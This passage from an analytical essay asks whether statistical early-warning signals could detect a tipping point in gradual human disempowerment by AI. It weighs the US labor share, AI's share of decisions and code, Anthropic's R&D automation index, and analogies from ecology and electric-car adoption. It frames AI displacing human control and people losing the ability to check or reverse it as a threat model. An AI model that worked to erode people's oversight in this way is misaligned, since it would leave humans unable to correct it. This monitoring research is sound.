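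All such corrections magnify small errors near the ends of the scale. In the self-esteem data, an analysis based on the logit produced three extreme outliers. Removing them changed the correlation between people's averages and their variability from 0.77 to −0.03. Mestdagh and colleagues recommend weighting observations in proportion to the square of the largest possible standard deviation, so that those near the ends count less. For shares, a month at 2 percent would get about one thirteenth of the weight of a month at 50 percent.

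*Skewness and Staging*, the most useful work on autocorrelation, examines whether people with more distress really recover from it more slowly. Almost two thirds of the 204 adults who gave daily ratings had answers bunched near zero, which psychologists call a floor effect. People with higher average distress also had higher autocorrelation, with a correlation of 0.55 or 0.64 depending on the statistical model. Critics had suggested that the floor effect produced this link.

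One of the models in *Skewness and Staging* treats a rating from 0 to 7 as the number of lit bulbs out of seven. A lit bulb stays on until the next rating with probability α, and a dark one lights up with probability β. The autocorrelation is α − β, the long-run fraction of lit bulbs is θ = β/(1 − α + β), and the variance is 7θ(1 − θ). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the average rating and the variance are both about 0.6. With α = 0.85 and β = 0.4, the average is about 5.1 and the variance about 1.4. The autocorrelation is 0.45 in both cases, so the variance more than doubles while the speed of recovery stays the same.

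*Skewness and Staging* simulated people with no link between average distress and autocorrelation, yet the standard analysis could still show one. The bias was positive if the analysis let residual variance differ between people, and negative if it assumed the same variance for everyone. The direction of the bias from a floor effect therefore depends on the analysis, and the only safe way to find out the effect is to simulate the exact analysis being used.

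Researchers have also tried to use these signals to predict relapses and other sudden changes in mental health. *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology* (Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues, 2024) reviews the results, which are poor. In a study that followed 122 at-risk young adults for half a year, the standard deviation rose beforehand in 30 to 38 percent of those whose mental health suddenly worsened, and rose in 33 to 40 percent of the others. Floor effects are one of several possible reasons. Another is that people in long studies gradually use a smaller part of the scale, which lowers the variance and may cancel a real rise. Staff who fill in the same form about an AI system every week for years might well do the same.

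### What satellites miss in dense forests

Ecologists estimate the resilience of forests from satellite indices of greenness. These indices rise as leaves are added to a sparse landscape, but hardly change in a dense forest, where they are already close to their maximum. This saturation reduces the fluctuations in the data even if the forest itself fluctuates as much as ever.

Smith and Boers (2023), in *Reliability of vegetation resilience estimates depends on biomass density*, tested for such problems by comparing two estimates of the recovery rate. Theory gives one formula based on autocorrelation and another based on variance, and their results should agree. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.91 in closed shrublands but only 0.22 in evergreen broadleaf forests, which include the tropical rainforests. Over wide parts of the tropics, the formulas gave no answer because they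 required the logarithm of a negative number. All five indices tested had the problem to some degree, including the one best known for saturating, so saturation may not be the only cause.

The share of decisions made by AI could saturate in a similar way. Once AI handles 98 percent of appeals, its share can rise by only two more percentage points, even though staff may still be losing the skills they would need to take the work back.

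Long satellite records often combine several sensors, and *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators* (2025) warns that differences in the sensors' noise distort both variance and autocorrelation. A change in the number of cases also changes the noise in a share, which distorts both measures in the same way. If the tax office in the earlier example went from 400 to 1,600 appeals a month while the AI's share stayed at 50 percent, the observed autocorrelation would rise from 0.19 to 0.45. Statistics on AI use are likely to cover more cases as more organizations start to keep them.

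An artifact can sometimes be ruled out because it would have the opposite effect to the one observed. *Spatial correlation increase in single-sensor satellite data reveals loss of Amazon rainforest resilience* (2023) found signs of falling resilience in the Amazon between 2002 and 2011. In more than three quarters of the cells, one microwave band showed both more biomass and less resilience. Saturation would have dampened the fluctuations as biomass grew, so it could not explain the result. Similarly, if the variance of a share rises while the share moves from 50 towards 90 percent, the increase cannot come from p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks as the share moves away from 50 percent.

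### Shares that add up to one

If AI makes a fraction p of decisions, people make 1 − p. The two series therefore have the same variance and autocorrelation, and their correlation is exactly −1. If a dashboard shows warnings in both, they are only one piece of evidence.

The constraint is less obvious with three or more shares. Because the total never changes, any share's covariances with the others must add up to minus its own variance, so at least one must be negative even if no real influence connects the parts. Sampling alone gives two shares of 10 percent a correlation of −0.11 and two shares of 45 percent a correlation of −0.82. This matters because Helmich and colleagues mention rising correlations between variables as a proposed warning signal.

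The list of measures by Kulveit and colleagues includes the shares of GDP that go to labor, to AI and to other capital. Suppose labor earns 60 units, AI 10 and other capital 30, and a boom then raises the income of other capital to 50. The labor share falls from 60 to 50 percent and the AI share from 10 to 8.3 percent, although neither labor nor AI earns any less.

The statistician John Aitchison proposed analyzing the logarithms of ratios between shares instead. In the example, labor earns six times as much as AI before and after the boom, so the log-ratio stays the same. Log-ratios therefore solve the problem of the fixed total, but they are noisy when a share is small, as is the logit, which is the log-ratio when there are only two shares. For two shares p and q estimated from n cases, the log-ratio's sampling variance is about (1/p + 1/q)/n, which becomes very large as either share approaches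 zero.

### How to check a warning

The first step is to calculate each month's sampling variance, p(1 − p)/n, from that month's share and number of cases, and compare the average with the variance observed around the trend. If the two are about equal, the series contains hardly any real fluctuation from which to measure recovery. If the observed variance is larger, the difference estimates V_s, and multiplying the observed autocorrelation by (V_s + V_m)/V_s gives an estimate of ρ. In the example at 50 percent, that estimate is 0.19 × 0.000825/0.0002, or about 0.8.

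Such an estimate needs a lot of data. With five years of monthly figures, the error in the observed variance is about 0.00017, almost as large as the 0.0002 the analyst wants to estimate. Appeals may also be less independent than the formula assumes. If they arrive in batches of ten and the scores within a batch have a correlation of 0.1, the sampling variance is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large. And if the same 400 taxpayers appear every month, sampling error carries over between months, and the correction for autocorrelation no longer works.

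Next, the analyst simulates the office without a tipping point. The simulated share follows the observed trend and uses the real number of cases each month, but the speed of recovery never changes. The analyst runs this simulation a thousand times, applies the same windows and detrending as for the real data, and counts how many runs have a τ at least as high as the real one. Ideally, the analyst does this once with real fluctuations that are constant in percentage points and once with real fluctuations that are constant in logits, because the second version can raise both indicators.

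*Measuring tropical rainforest resilience under non-Gaussian disturbances* (2023) tested a procedure on simulated data, which revealed a false alarm in about 10 percent of the cases in which resilience was not declining. Ignoring series with low autocorrelation reduced this to about 2 percent. But for a share based on few cases, that filter would discard real warnings along with false ones, because sampling noise can make a true autocorrelation of 0.8 look like 0.19.

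Repeating the analysis on both the original and the arcsine scale can help identify a false warning. If the variance rises only on the original scale, sampling is the likely cause. If it rises only on the arcsine scale while the share approaches 0 or 100 percent, the cause may be that this scale stretches differences near its ends. A rise on both scales is a more convincing warning, though stronger shocks could still explain it.

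Using more cases is better than any of these corrections. If V_s is 0.0002 and the share is 50 percent, n must be at least 12,500 a month to keep the sampling variance to a tenth of V_s or less. A national tax agency might decide that many appeals, but a local office would have to pool several years of them and could then no longer detect a recovery that takes months.

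## Would the labor share show it?

The labor share largely avoids the sampling problem, and the official US series goes back to 1947, much further than any statistic on AI use.

### What the figure includes

The labor share is what labor earns, including benefits as well as wages, divided by the value of output, with both in current dollars. In the US nonfarm business sector it was a preliminary 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in the series, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

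Labor income is harder to measure for the self-employed because their income pays for both their work and their equipment. The Bureau assumes that they earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector. Suppose employees earn $40 an hour, a freelance translator works 1,500 hours a year, and competition from AI cuts her income from $60,000 to $30,000. If her hours and the employees' pay stay the same, the Bureau still counts $60,000 as labor income. Output has fallen by $30,000, so the labor share rises slightly.

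The figure also leaves out general government, nonprofit institutions and households, so the hypothetical tax office could replace its entire staff with AI without directly changing the labor share.

Other definitions of the labor share give different levels. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports the Commerce Department's figure for the same quarter, which is employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. That figure counts none of what the self-employed earn as labor income. This matters most for comparisons between countries. Suppose employees earn 57 percent of output and work 95 percent of all hours in one country, but earn 42 percent and work 70 percent in another. If the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees, the labor share is 60 percent in both. Trends are easier to compare than levels,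 and *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes declining labor shares across advanced economies since the 1980s.

Depreciation also affects the labor share, because gross output includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. In *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History*, a column in Texas Border Business, the economist Ray Perryman cites an estimate that depreciation takes nearly 17 cents of every dollar of gross income. If workers earn 54 of every 100 dollars and depreciation takes 17, workers get 65 percent of the remaining 83. Suppose short-lived computer equipment then raises depreciation to 20 dollars and workers still get 65 percent of the rest. Their share of gross output falls to 52 percent, even though the split between workers and owners of capital after depreciation hasn't changed.

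Finally, the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises its figures. It first put the labor share for the second quarter of 2026 at 52.9 percent, and a month later at 52.8. The cost and price indexes it published in November imply about 53.4. For the first quarter, Hiring Lab reported 54.1 percent and Quartz (2026) reported 53.7 after a revision, while the November indexes imply 54.0. On those indexes, the share has moved by about 0.25 percentage points in an average quarter since the start of 2024, so the second-quarter revision was more than twice the typical quarterly change.

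### Why it has fallen

The Bureau's series has been less stable than the data set behind Kulveit and colleagues' figure of around 60 percent for over a century. Perryman writes that the Bureau's measure generally stayed between 60 and 66 percent for much of the postwar period and was over 64 percent in 2001. It then dropped substantially after the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009, and again from the beginning of 2025.

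Economists disagree about how much of the long decline is due to automation and how much to the market power of large firms. In UA.News' *Labor's share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%*, the economist Raymond Robertson blames both automation that displaces workers and a shift of income towards capital. Perryman also links the decline to technology, because the two trends track each other closely. This link is weak evidence about AI, because most of the decline came too early. In the November indexes, the labor share was about 54.7 percent in early 2024, little more than a year after the release of ChatGPT, so over four fifths of the fall since 2001 had already happened.

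Short-run movements can have even less to do with automation. The labor share equals the labor cost of a unit of output divided by its price. In the second quarter of 2026, unit labor costs rose at an annual rate of 1.9 percent, but prices rose at 7.0 percent. Over one quarter, that gap lowers a 54 percent share by about 0.7 percentage points, roughly the fall that the November indexes imply. If labor costs had been the same but prices had risen at 2.0 percent, as they did the following quarter, the share would hardly have moved.

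### How automation changes the share

Economists often describe production with two inputs, capital K and labor L. In the version with a constant elasticity of substitution, output is

Y = [(BK)^((ε−1)/ε) + (AL)^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

Here B and A are the productivities of capital and labor, and ε measures how easily one can replace the other. If machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to labor, firms use ε percent more of them relative to labor. When competitive firms pay each input what an extra unit of it adds to output, capital's share divided by labor's share equals (BK/AL)^((ε−1)/ε). The example below starts from a labor share of 60 percent and increases the effective amount of machines, BK, relative to that of labor, AL.

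| Increase in machines relative to labor | Labor share if ε = 0.5 | If ε = 1 | If ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 times | 75% | 60% | 51% |
| 10 times | 94% | 60% | 32% |

When ε is below 1, firms can't easily replace people with machines. As machines become plentiful, their price falls faster in percentage terms than their number grows, so labor's share of income rises. When ε is above 1, firms replace people so readily that the price of machines falls more slowly than their number grows, and labor's share falls. When ε is exactly 1, labor's share stays the same.

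Wages can rise while the labor share falls. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI reduces the labor share when the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI is above 1, but reduces wages only when it is above about 3. Between those values, wages rise, but the economy grows faster. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) makes a similar argument with data from the United States and eleven other industrialized countries.

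In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. With an elasticity that low, more and better machines alone should have raised the labor share. A model in which machines also take over tasks from people can explain why it fell.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the best-known models of this kind. In Jones and Tonetti's version, production consists of many tasks, and firms assign each one to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. The tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so even an unlimited amount of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Automation raises capital's share by giving machines more tasks, but lowers it by making machines better at the tasks they already do.

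If all tasks are equally important and ε between tasks is 0.5, their formulas reduce to

capital's share / labor's share = (m/(1 − m))² / κ

where m is the fraction of tasks that machines do, and κ is how much all the machines could produce relative to all the workers if both did the same task. With assumed values:

| Tasks done by machines | Machine capacity κ | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 60% |
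| 90% | 30 | 27% |
| 90% | 121.5 | 60% |
| 90% | 300 | 79% |
| 99% | 14,700 | 60% |

The labor share is the same whether machines do half the tasks or 99 percent of them, provided their capacity grows fast enough. When machines do 90 percent of the tasks, the labor share can be below, at or above its starting level.

### Why it could hold up until late

If κ stays at 14,700 while machines take over the last tasks, the labor share falls from 60 percent to 27 percent when machines do 99.5 percent of tasks, and to 1.5 percent when they do 99.9 percent. Once machines can do everything, workers compete directly with them at every task and get less than 0.01 percent of income. Someone watching only the labor share would have seen nothing unusual until machines did 99 percent of the work.

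This collapse is steep but not a tipping point, because technology determines the labor share at every moment, and the share would rise again if people took the tasks back. The model has no recovery process that could slow down. Any tipping point in human influence would have to come from feedbacks that the model leaves out, and these could tip the system while the labor share was still at 60 percent.

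The main disagreement in recent work is over whether machines will ever take over the last human tasks. In a talk on their model, Jones and Tonetti presented three scenarios. If every task is automated, the labor share falls to zero. If a fixed set of tasks stays human, capital's share falls to zero. If human tasks dwindle but never disappear, capital's share stays around one third. The model has some empirical basis, but Jones and Tonetti measured which tasks firms had automated by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research, a measurement they call "heroic".

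Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that computers can eventually do all economically valuable work. The economy then automates every bottleneck, or task essential to growth. People may keep some other work, and wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. The labor share falls to zero even though, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarizes the result, total wages end up no lower than before.

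*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) replies that some essential physical work may remain impossible to automate. If output combines cognitive and physical work with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and physical work has a weight of 0.3, labor keeps 30 percent of income no matter how much computing power grows. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* instead places the bottleneck in people's ability to verify what AI has done. In that case, people could remain nominally indispensable while checking less and less of the work.

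New kinds of work could also restore the share. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labor share dips while AI spreads, then settles at about 40 percent if no new human tasks appear, or about 60 percent if new tasks balance the automated ones. These results depend on assumptions about tasks that don't exist yet. Still, they show that a rise after a fall need not be a recovery in the sense that matters here, because the economy has changed in the meantime.

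### Does the labor share take part in the feedback?

Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think it does. Workers can strike, and consumers can boycott a company or buy something else. Both lose power when AI can do the work and less of the economy's income goes to wages. Firms then have less reason to cater to people, and people have less reason to learn skills that AI may soon make worthless. Having fewer skilled people makes AI even more attractive. If income also supports political influence, voters may become less able to change course.

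Under perfect competition, the labor share also measures how much the economy depends on people, at least for small changes in labor, regardless of what workers do with their income. It equals the percentage of output lost when 1 percent of labor is withdrawn. At a labor share of 53 percent, losing 1 percent of labor reduces output by about 0.53 percent.

But real markets aren't perfectly competitive, and the labor share falls if firms gain market power, even when they need their workers as much as before. People can also receive income from shares, pensions or government payments. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which people stay wealthy as the labor share approaches zero but lose their role in economic decisions. A wage subsidy could restore the labor share without returning any decisions to people.

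The evidence that the labor share is a late result is stronger. In the production models above, the share depends mainly on technology and the supply of machines. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* includes an effect in the other direction, because total saving falls when income moves from capital to labor, but this effect doesn't depend on workers' leverage. Feedback plays a small role partly by assumption, since these models are meant to explain growth and income rather than political power. Still, a firm has to hand over work, rearrange jobs and stop hiring before wages respond. AI may have been making the relevant decisions for years by the time labor income has fallen enough to weaken voters or consumers.

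Researchers could test the feedback argument by looking at what happens after something unrelated to AI moves the labor share. If the inflation of spring 2026 reduced workers' leverage, the firms where labor's share fell most should then have automated more than similar firms. If they didn't, the labor share is probably only a side effect.

### A mixed signal with uneven errors

Even if labor income is part of the feedback, the published labor share measures it poorly. Inflation, depreciation, market power and recessions all move the share, making the signal harder to distinguish from unrelated fluctuations. Lohmann and Gottwald also recommend that a warning measure keep moving in one direction, which the labor share may not do as automation proceeds. In the task example, it could be 27, 60 or 79 percent with machines doing the same 90 percent of tasks.

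Recessions and the pandemic are visible shocks that an analyst can date, but they are far from steady and they move both parts of the ratio. When sales collapse, output can fall before firms cut staff, and the labor share then rises for a while without any gain in human influence.

Measurement error depends more on the age of a figure than on its level. Older quarters have gone through several revisions and recent ones have not, so an early window and a late one contain data of different quality. An analyst could reduce this difference in quality by using only figures from the same stage of publication, such as the Bureau's first estimates. Errors can also carry over from quarter to quarter and raise the autocorrelation, because one revision can change many quarters. The September 2026 revision, for example, changed figures back to 2021.

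### Eighty years of data are too few

Suppose the autocorrelation of the labor share is 0.8 in one window of 40 quarters and 0.9 in the next. The recovery time, −1/ln φ, has then doubled from 4.5 to 9.5 quarters. The usual approximation for the standard error of an autocorrelation φ estimated from n observations is √((1 − φ²)/n), which gives 0.095 for the first window and 0.069 for the second. The standard error of the difference is

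√(0.095² + 0.069²) ≈ 0.12

This is larger than the difference of 0.1. If recovery had not changed, with φ at 0.8 in both windows, an increase of 0.1 or more would appear by chance more than one time in five.

Even a much larger slowdown would be hard to detect. If φ rose to 0.95, the recovery time would be more than four times as long as before, but the difference between the two estimates of φ would be only 1.4 times its standard error. The difference reaches about twice its standard error only when φ is 0.99 and a recovery takes roughly 25 years. Estimates of φ from short series also tend to be too low, by about (1 + 3φ)/n, or 0.09 in both windows. This bias largely cancels when the windows are compared, but it makes each recovery time look much shorter than it is.

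Each window would need (0.36 + 0.19)/0.05² = 220 quarters, or 55 years, for the increase from 0.8 to 0.9 to be twice its standard error. Two such windows require 110 years of data, and the series has just under 80. Windows that long would also be useless for AI, since Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen require the driver to stay nearly constant within a window.

Monthly figures would not solve the problem, because a ten-year window contains only about nine recovery times of 4.5 quarters, or four of 9.5 quarters, at any sampling rate. If shocks stayed steady, variance would roughly double along with the recovery time, but with so few recoveries in each window, that doubling would also be smaller than its standard error on a logarithmic scale.

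The two most recent ten-year windows run from late 2006 to late 2016 and from late 2016 to the third quarter of 2026. Even a clear difference between them would be hard to attribute to AI, because the first includes the financial crisis and the second includes the pandemic and the six years before ChatGPT's release.

Pooling countries is more promising. If twelve countries had independent shocks and all slowed down by the same amount, the standard error would fall from 0.12 to 0.034, and the difference would be almost three times the standard error. But recessions and energy prices affect many countries at once, so the twelve series would contain much less information than twelve independent ones. AI may also spread through the countries at different speeds, so some might slow down while others did not.

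## Would the share of decisions made by AI show it?

The share of decisions made by AI seems a better measure than the labor share because it tracks the handover of work directly, while the labor share moves only after firms have handed work over. In the model of Park and colleagues, delegation is a state variable rather than a late result. But the labor share has an official definition, and there is no agreed definition of a decision made by AI.

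### Four ways to count the same loans

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications a month. Loan officers handle 100 large business loans on their own, and an AI system assesses the other 900. The bank decides 500 small loans from the AI's assessment alone. Officers look at the remaining 400, approve the AI's recommendation in 380 cases and change it in 20.

People could have changed some of these decisions. A manager had a day to stop 100 of the 500 automatic ones but stopped none. Nobody could have changed the other 400. Of the 380 recommendations that officers approved, 250 came without the applicant's documents and with a target of one minute per case, so the officers had no real chance to decide otherwise.

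| What counts as AI's decision | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI produced the assessment | 900 | 90% |
| A person approved AI's recommendation | 380 | 38% |
| AI decided and nobody reviewed it | 500 | 50% |
| Nobody could have decided differently | 650 | 65% |

The four shares can also move in different directions. Suppose a new law requires a person to sign every decision, and the bank gives the 500 automatic cases to the same officers, who sign them all. The unreviewed share falls from 50 percent to zero, and the approved share rises from 38 to 88 percent. The share of cases that nobody could have decided differently probably also rises, because the officers now have less than half as much time per case.

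That last share comes closest to measuring human influence, but no log contains it because it depends on what people could have done. Companies therefore publish figures that are easier to count. One way to estimate the share is to plant errors among the cases and see whether officers catch them.

### What the AI companies publish

Google said that AI generated 25 percent of its new code in October 2024, 50 percent in fall 2025 and 75 percent in April 2026. Its engineers review and accept this code, so the figures mix the first two definitions. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI model, Claude, wrote over 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its own software in May 2026.

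AI's share of decisions can rise without people doing any less. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that code commits (saved sets of changes) per engineer at Anthropic rose about 5.1-fold between December 2025 and May 2026. Suppose an engineer once wrote all 100 of her monthly commits and now makes 510. If AI writes 80 percent of those, she still writes 102 herself.

The share also depends on whose code one counts. The State of AI reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI was writing 90 percent of the company's code, then narrowed the claim to some teams. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for only 4.5 percent of public commits on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That figure covers one product, so the share for all AI must be higher.

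Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers the company's AI research and development, not just coding. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Over 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5, so the share attributed to AI depends on which level is used as the cutoff.

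Anthropic's own models rated this work using Slack messages and other internal records, so a change of model could move the index even if the work stayed the same. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using its own models as raters and the lack of a standard method.

People can also be said to "supervise" work they barely check. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, AI agents working interactively with employees put in six times as many hours as the employees did. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If they don't read it, some of the output that counts as supervised belongs in the bank's third or fourth category.

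### Who decides within a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides the most direct measurement of how decisions are split between people and AI, based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, labeled each as planning (what to do) or execution (how to do it), and attributed it to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

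The combined share depends on how finely the classifier divides the work. If a session contains ten decisions of each kind, Claude makes 3 + 8 = 11 of the 20, or 55 percent. If the classifier splits the same execution work into 90 small decisions, Claude makes 3 + 72 = 75 of 100, or 75 percent. The two shares are more useful when reported separately, since a person who chooses the goal and leaves the details to Claude may keep a lot of influence. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, where people probably decide least.

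### The one share that has hardly risen

The Anthropic Economic Index tracks how people use Claude across many kinds of work. It separates automation, in which Claude completes a task with little input, from augmentation, in which the user and Claude work on it together. The first values, in February 2025, were 57 percent augmentation and 43 percent automation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). By September 2025, automation had overtaken augmentation, as eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports. Augmentation recovered to 52 percent in November and 53 percent in February 2026, according to PPC Land.

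These values look more like a share with a resting level than the code figures do, but the sample may explain that. They cover conversations on Claude.ai, and people may have moved the work they delegate most to other products. In the September 2025 data, businesses that connected their own software to Claude used it in automated ways 77 percent of the time. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) rates Claude's autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5 and finds it 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in ordinary conversations. About two thirds of that gap comes from people delegating more on the same tasks. For example, a typical blog post took 13 rounds in a conversation but a single prompt in Claude Code.

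Definitions change too. PPC Land attributes a sharp fall in automation among business users in early 2026 to a change in how workflows were classified. To someone testing for slowing down, such a break looks like a shock from which the series never recovers.

One improvement in the June report is that Anthropic now samples conversations every day rather than for one week per report. The daily data also show patterns that have nothing to do with resilience. Personal use rises from about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to almost 50 percent at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and dropped sharply on April 16. They dropped because the deadline had passed, not because people were taking work back from AI.

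None of these series seems to have a value newer than October 2026. In mid-November, Anthropic still listed the Economic Index as last updated on June 26, and in mid-October, EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still cited the August figure of 26 percent. The newest evidence, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published on November 23, is a set of interviews with 58 companies that use Claude, rather than a share. The companies described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and often found AI most valuable when they reorganized jobs around it.

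### Does more AI mean less influence?

The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects measures of AI's role in society as indicators of gradual disempowerment. A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, objects that such measures don't separate uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they may simply be getting more done.

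Anthropic's coding study supports the objection. Claude took about 12 actions per prompt for users whom the classifier rated as experts and about 5 for novices. When a session ran into trouble, 19 percent of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent of everyone else. A measure based on delegation alone would rank the users who delegated the most work per prompt as the least powerful, even though they were also better at recovering when a session went wrong.

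The post suggests combining adoption figures with interviews and people's reports about their own situation, and testing whether people can predict what a system will do or just rubber-stamp its decisions. It also proposes a formal measure of power, roughly how well someone could achieve many different goals from their present position. The post warns that having many options is not enough if people don't know what each one does, as with a remote control for the universe whose buttons they don't understand.

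One reply argues that the quality of the interface matters as well as the range of options. Programming sound waves directly can produce any sound, but a piano gives most people more power to make music. Another reply questions whether the concept is clear enough to measure. The humans in Iain Banks' Culture novels live well but have no power over the AI Minds that run their society, and the commenter wonders whether they are empowered, pets or both. A third reply points out that testing individual reviewers misses failures of the institution, which may be slow to act on a correctly reported problem or avoid acting for fear of liability.

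Self-reports can miss a loss of skill. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 users, those who delegated more reported learning as much as the others, but Anthropic concedes that people's skills can erode while they believe they are learning.

The warning would come from how slowly the share recovers, but this is ambiguous in a similar way to its level. Suppose the bank's officers hand all their cases to AI during a busy month, then take twice as long as last year to resume the work. They may have forgotten how to assess a loan, or they may be in no hurry because they found that the AI does it better. The share looks the same in both cases, although only the first is a loss of influence.

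### Why a rising share has no level to return to

Recovery needs a resting level, and a share that climbs from less than 1 percent to 26 percent in half a year doesn't have one. The simplest model of how a new technology spreads shows what goes wrong. Users recruit non-users, so the share s grows at the rate

ds/dt = r·s(1 − s)

where r is the speed of adoption. This produces an S-shaped curve. On the logit scale, z = ln(s/(1 − s)), the equation becomes dz/dt = r, which doesn't depend on z. A shock that puts adoption a month ahead of schedule therefore leaves it a month ahead for good. An analyst who knew the exact trend would measure a recovery rate of zero from beginning to end. In a fold, that happens only at the tipping point, but this model has no fold.

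The share may have a resting level that itself moves. If the share approaches this level at the rate α while the level rises by v a month, the share ends up trailing it by v/α. Claude's share of led work rose by about 4 percentage points a month, so with a recovery time (1/α) of six months it would trail by about 25 points, as much as the entire rise so far. Deviations from the share's expected path die away at the rate α, but they can be seen only if that path is known. With a handful of values, any smooth curve that follows the data closely also removes most of the deviations. Google's three figures are too few to measure recovery at all.

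Knowing the date of a shock doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose AI's share is rising by 4 points a month and an outage lowers it by 4 points. The share will be back at its old level after a month even if nobody has resumed using AI for the affected tasks. If a shock instead raises the share by 4 points, the share may never return to its old level, however quickly people take the extra work back, because the trend keeps pushing it up.

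### The closest real test

Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, looked for slowing in a real adoption share. They measured the daily share of advertisement views that went to electric cars on Auto Trader, the UK's largest car sales website, from the start of 2018 to July 2023. Most of the cars were second-hand. They wanted to know whether the existing stable state, the dominance of petrol and diesel cars, was losing resilience.

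They had an independent reason to expect a tipping point, because Norway's car market had already switched to electric cars. Growing sales could also make batteries cheaper and chargers more worthwhile to build, both of which would attract more buyers.

Five events made the share jump. Two were government announcements about banning new petrol cars, in February and November 2020. The others were a fuel shortage in September 2021 and sharp rises in fuel prices in March and June 2022. After each event, Boulton and colleagues counted the days until the share had fallen 75 percent of the way from its peak back to its lowest value in the ten days before the jump. This return time grew more than sixfold between the November 2020 announcement and the June 2022 price rise.

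They also removed the trend with a moving average and calculated autocorrelation and variance in sliding two-year windows. Both rose, with a Kendall's τ of 0.76 for autocorrelation (p = 0.016) and 0.89 for variance (p < 0.001). The increases persisted with different window lengths and ways of removing the trend, including one that filtered out the five jumps.

The return times are the most striking result, but the kind of shock changed over time. An announcement is news for a few days, whereas high fuel prices last for weeks and keep giving people a reason to look at electric cars. Boulton and colleagues argue that measuring the return relative to each jump makes the events comparable, but this corrects for the height of the jumps, not for how long their causes lasted.

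The rising trend may also have lengthened the return times, since Boulton and colleagues describe removing it only for the other two indicators. Suppose the share jumps and the jump dies away with a recovery time of ten days. Without a trend, the share has lost 75 percent of the jump after 14 days. If the underlying share rises each day by 0.5 percent of the jump's height, the same fall takes more than 18 days. At 1 percent a day, the share never falls that far.

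The rise in variance is weak evidence because the share grew. If shocks act on the odds, growth from 1 to 4 percent alone raises the variance about fifteenfold. Autocorrelation is more informative, but the 1,286 overlapping windows contain fewer than three windows' worth of separate data. Boulton and colleagues tested significance by shuffling the detrended values 10,000 times. Shuffling removes all memory from the series, whereas a stricter test would keep the memory constant.

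When the data were split by price, cars costing £10,000 to £20,000 seemed to have tipped in December 2022, after both indicators had risen. But most trends within price bands were not statistically significant, especially those in autocorrelation. The upturn in views also had a simpler cause, which was that many cars came off three-year leases from March 2023 and the extra supply pushed prices down.

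Later evidence doesn't settle whether the market tipped. In July 2026, Broker News reported that dealers still described used electric cars as being at a tipping point. Sales had grown by 32 percent in the first quarter, after growing by 45 percent in the previous 12 months. That growth is consistent with a market that has tipped, but also with an S-shaped curve that has no tipping point.

### How far this carries over to AI

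Advertisement views change quickly and are easy to reverse. Someone who looks at electric cars during a fuel shortage can go back to petrol cars the next day, but a bank that has laid off its loan officers cannot rehire them overnight. The share of the bank's decisions made by AI would therefore recover more slowly, and a longer series would be needed to detect a change. The study used more than five years of daily data, and no published series on AI decisions comes close to that.

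The car study also began when electric cars had only a tiny share of views, so it could measure the resilience of the established state. Programming at Google and Anthropic is well past that stage. An equivalent study of AI would track work that people still mostly do themselves, such as the hypothetical bank's business loans. It would need a daily count, a fixed definition of what is counted, and a record of every outage, price change and new model.

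Where AI already does most of the work, one can still measure the resilience of the new state. Global Tipping Points proposes using the same indicators to detect when a new technology is becoming more firmly established. At a company where AI writes 80 percent of the code, how quickly that share recovers after an outage shows how strongly the company is drawn to using AI. If recovery gets faster from one outage to the next, AI's role is probably becoming harder to reverse, although recovery would also get faster if engineers simply liked the tool more.

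## Would the rate at which people override AI show it?

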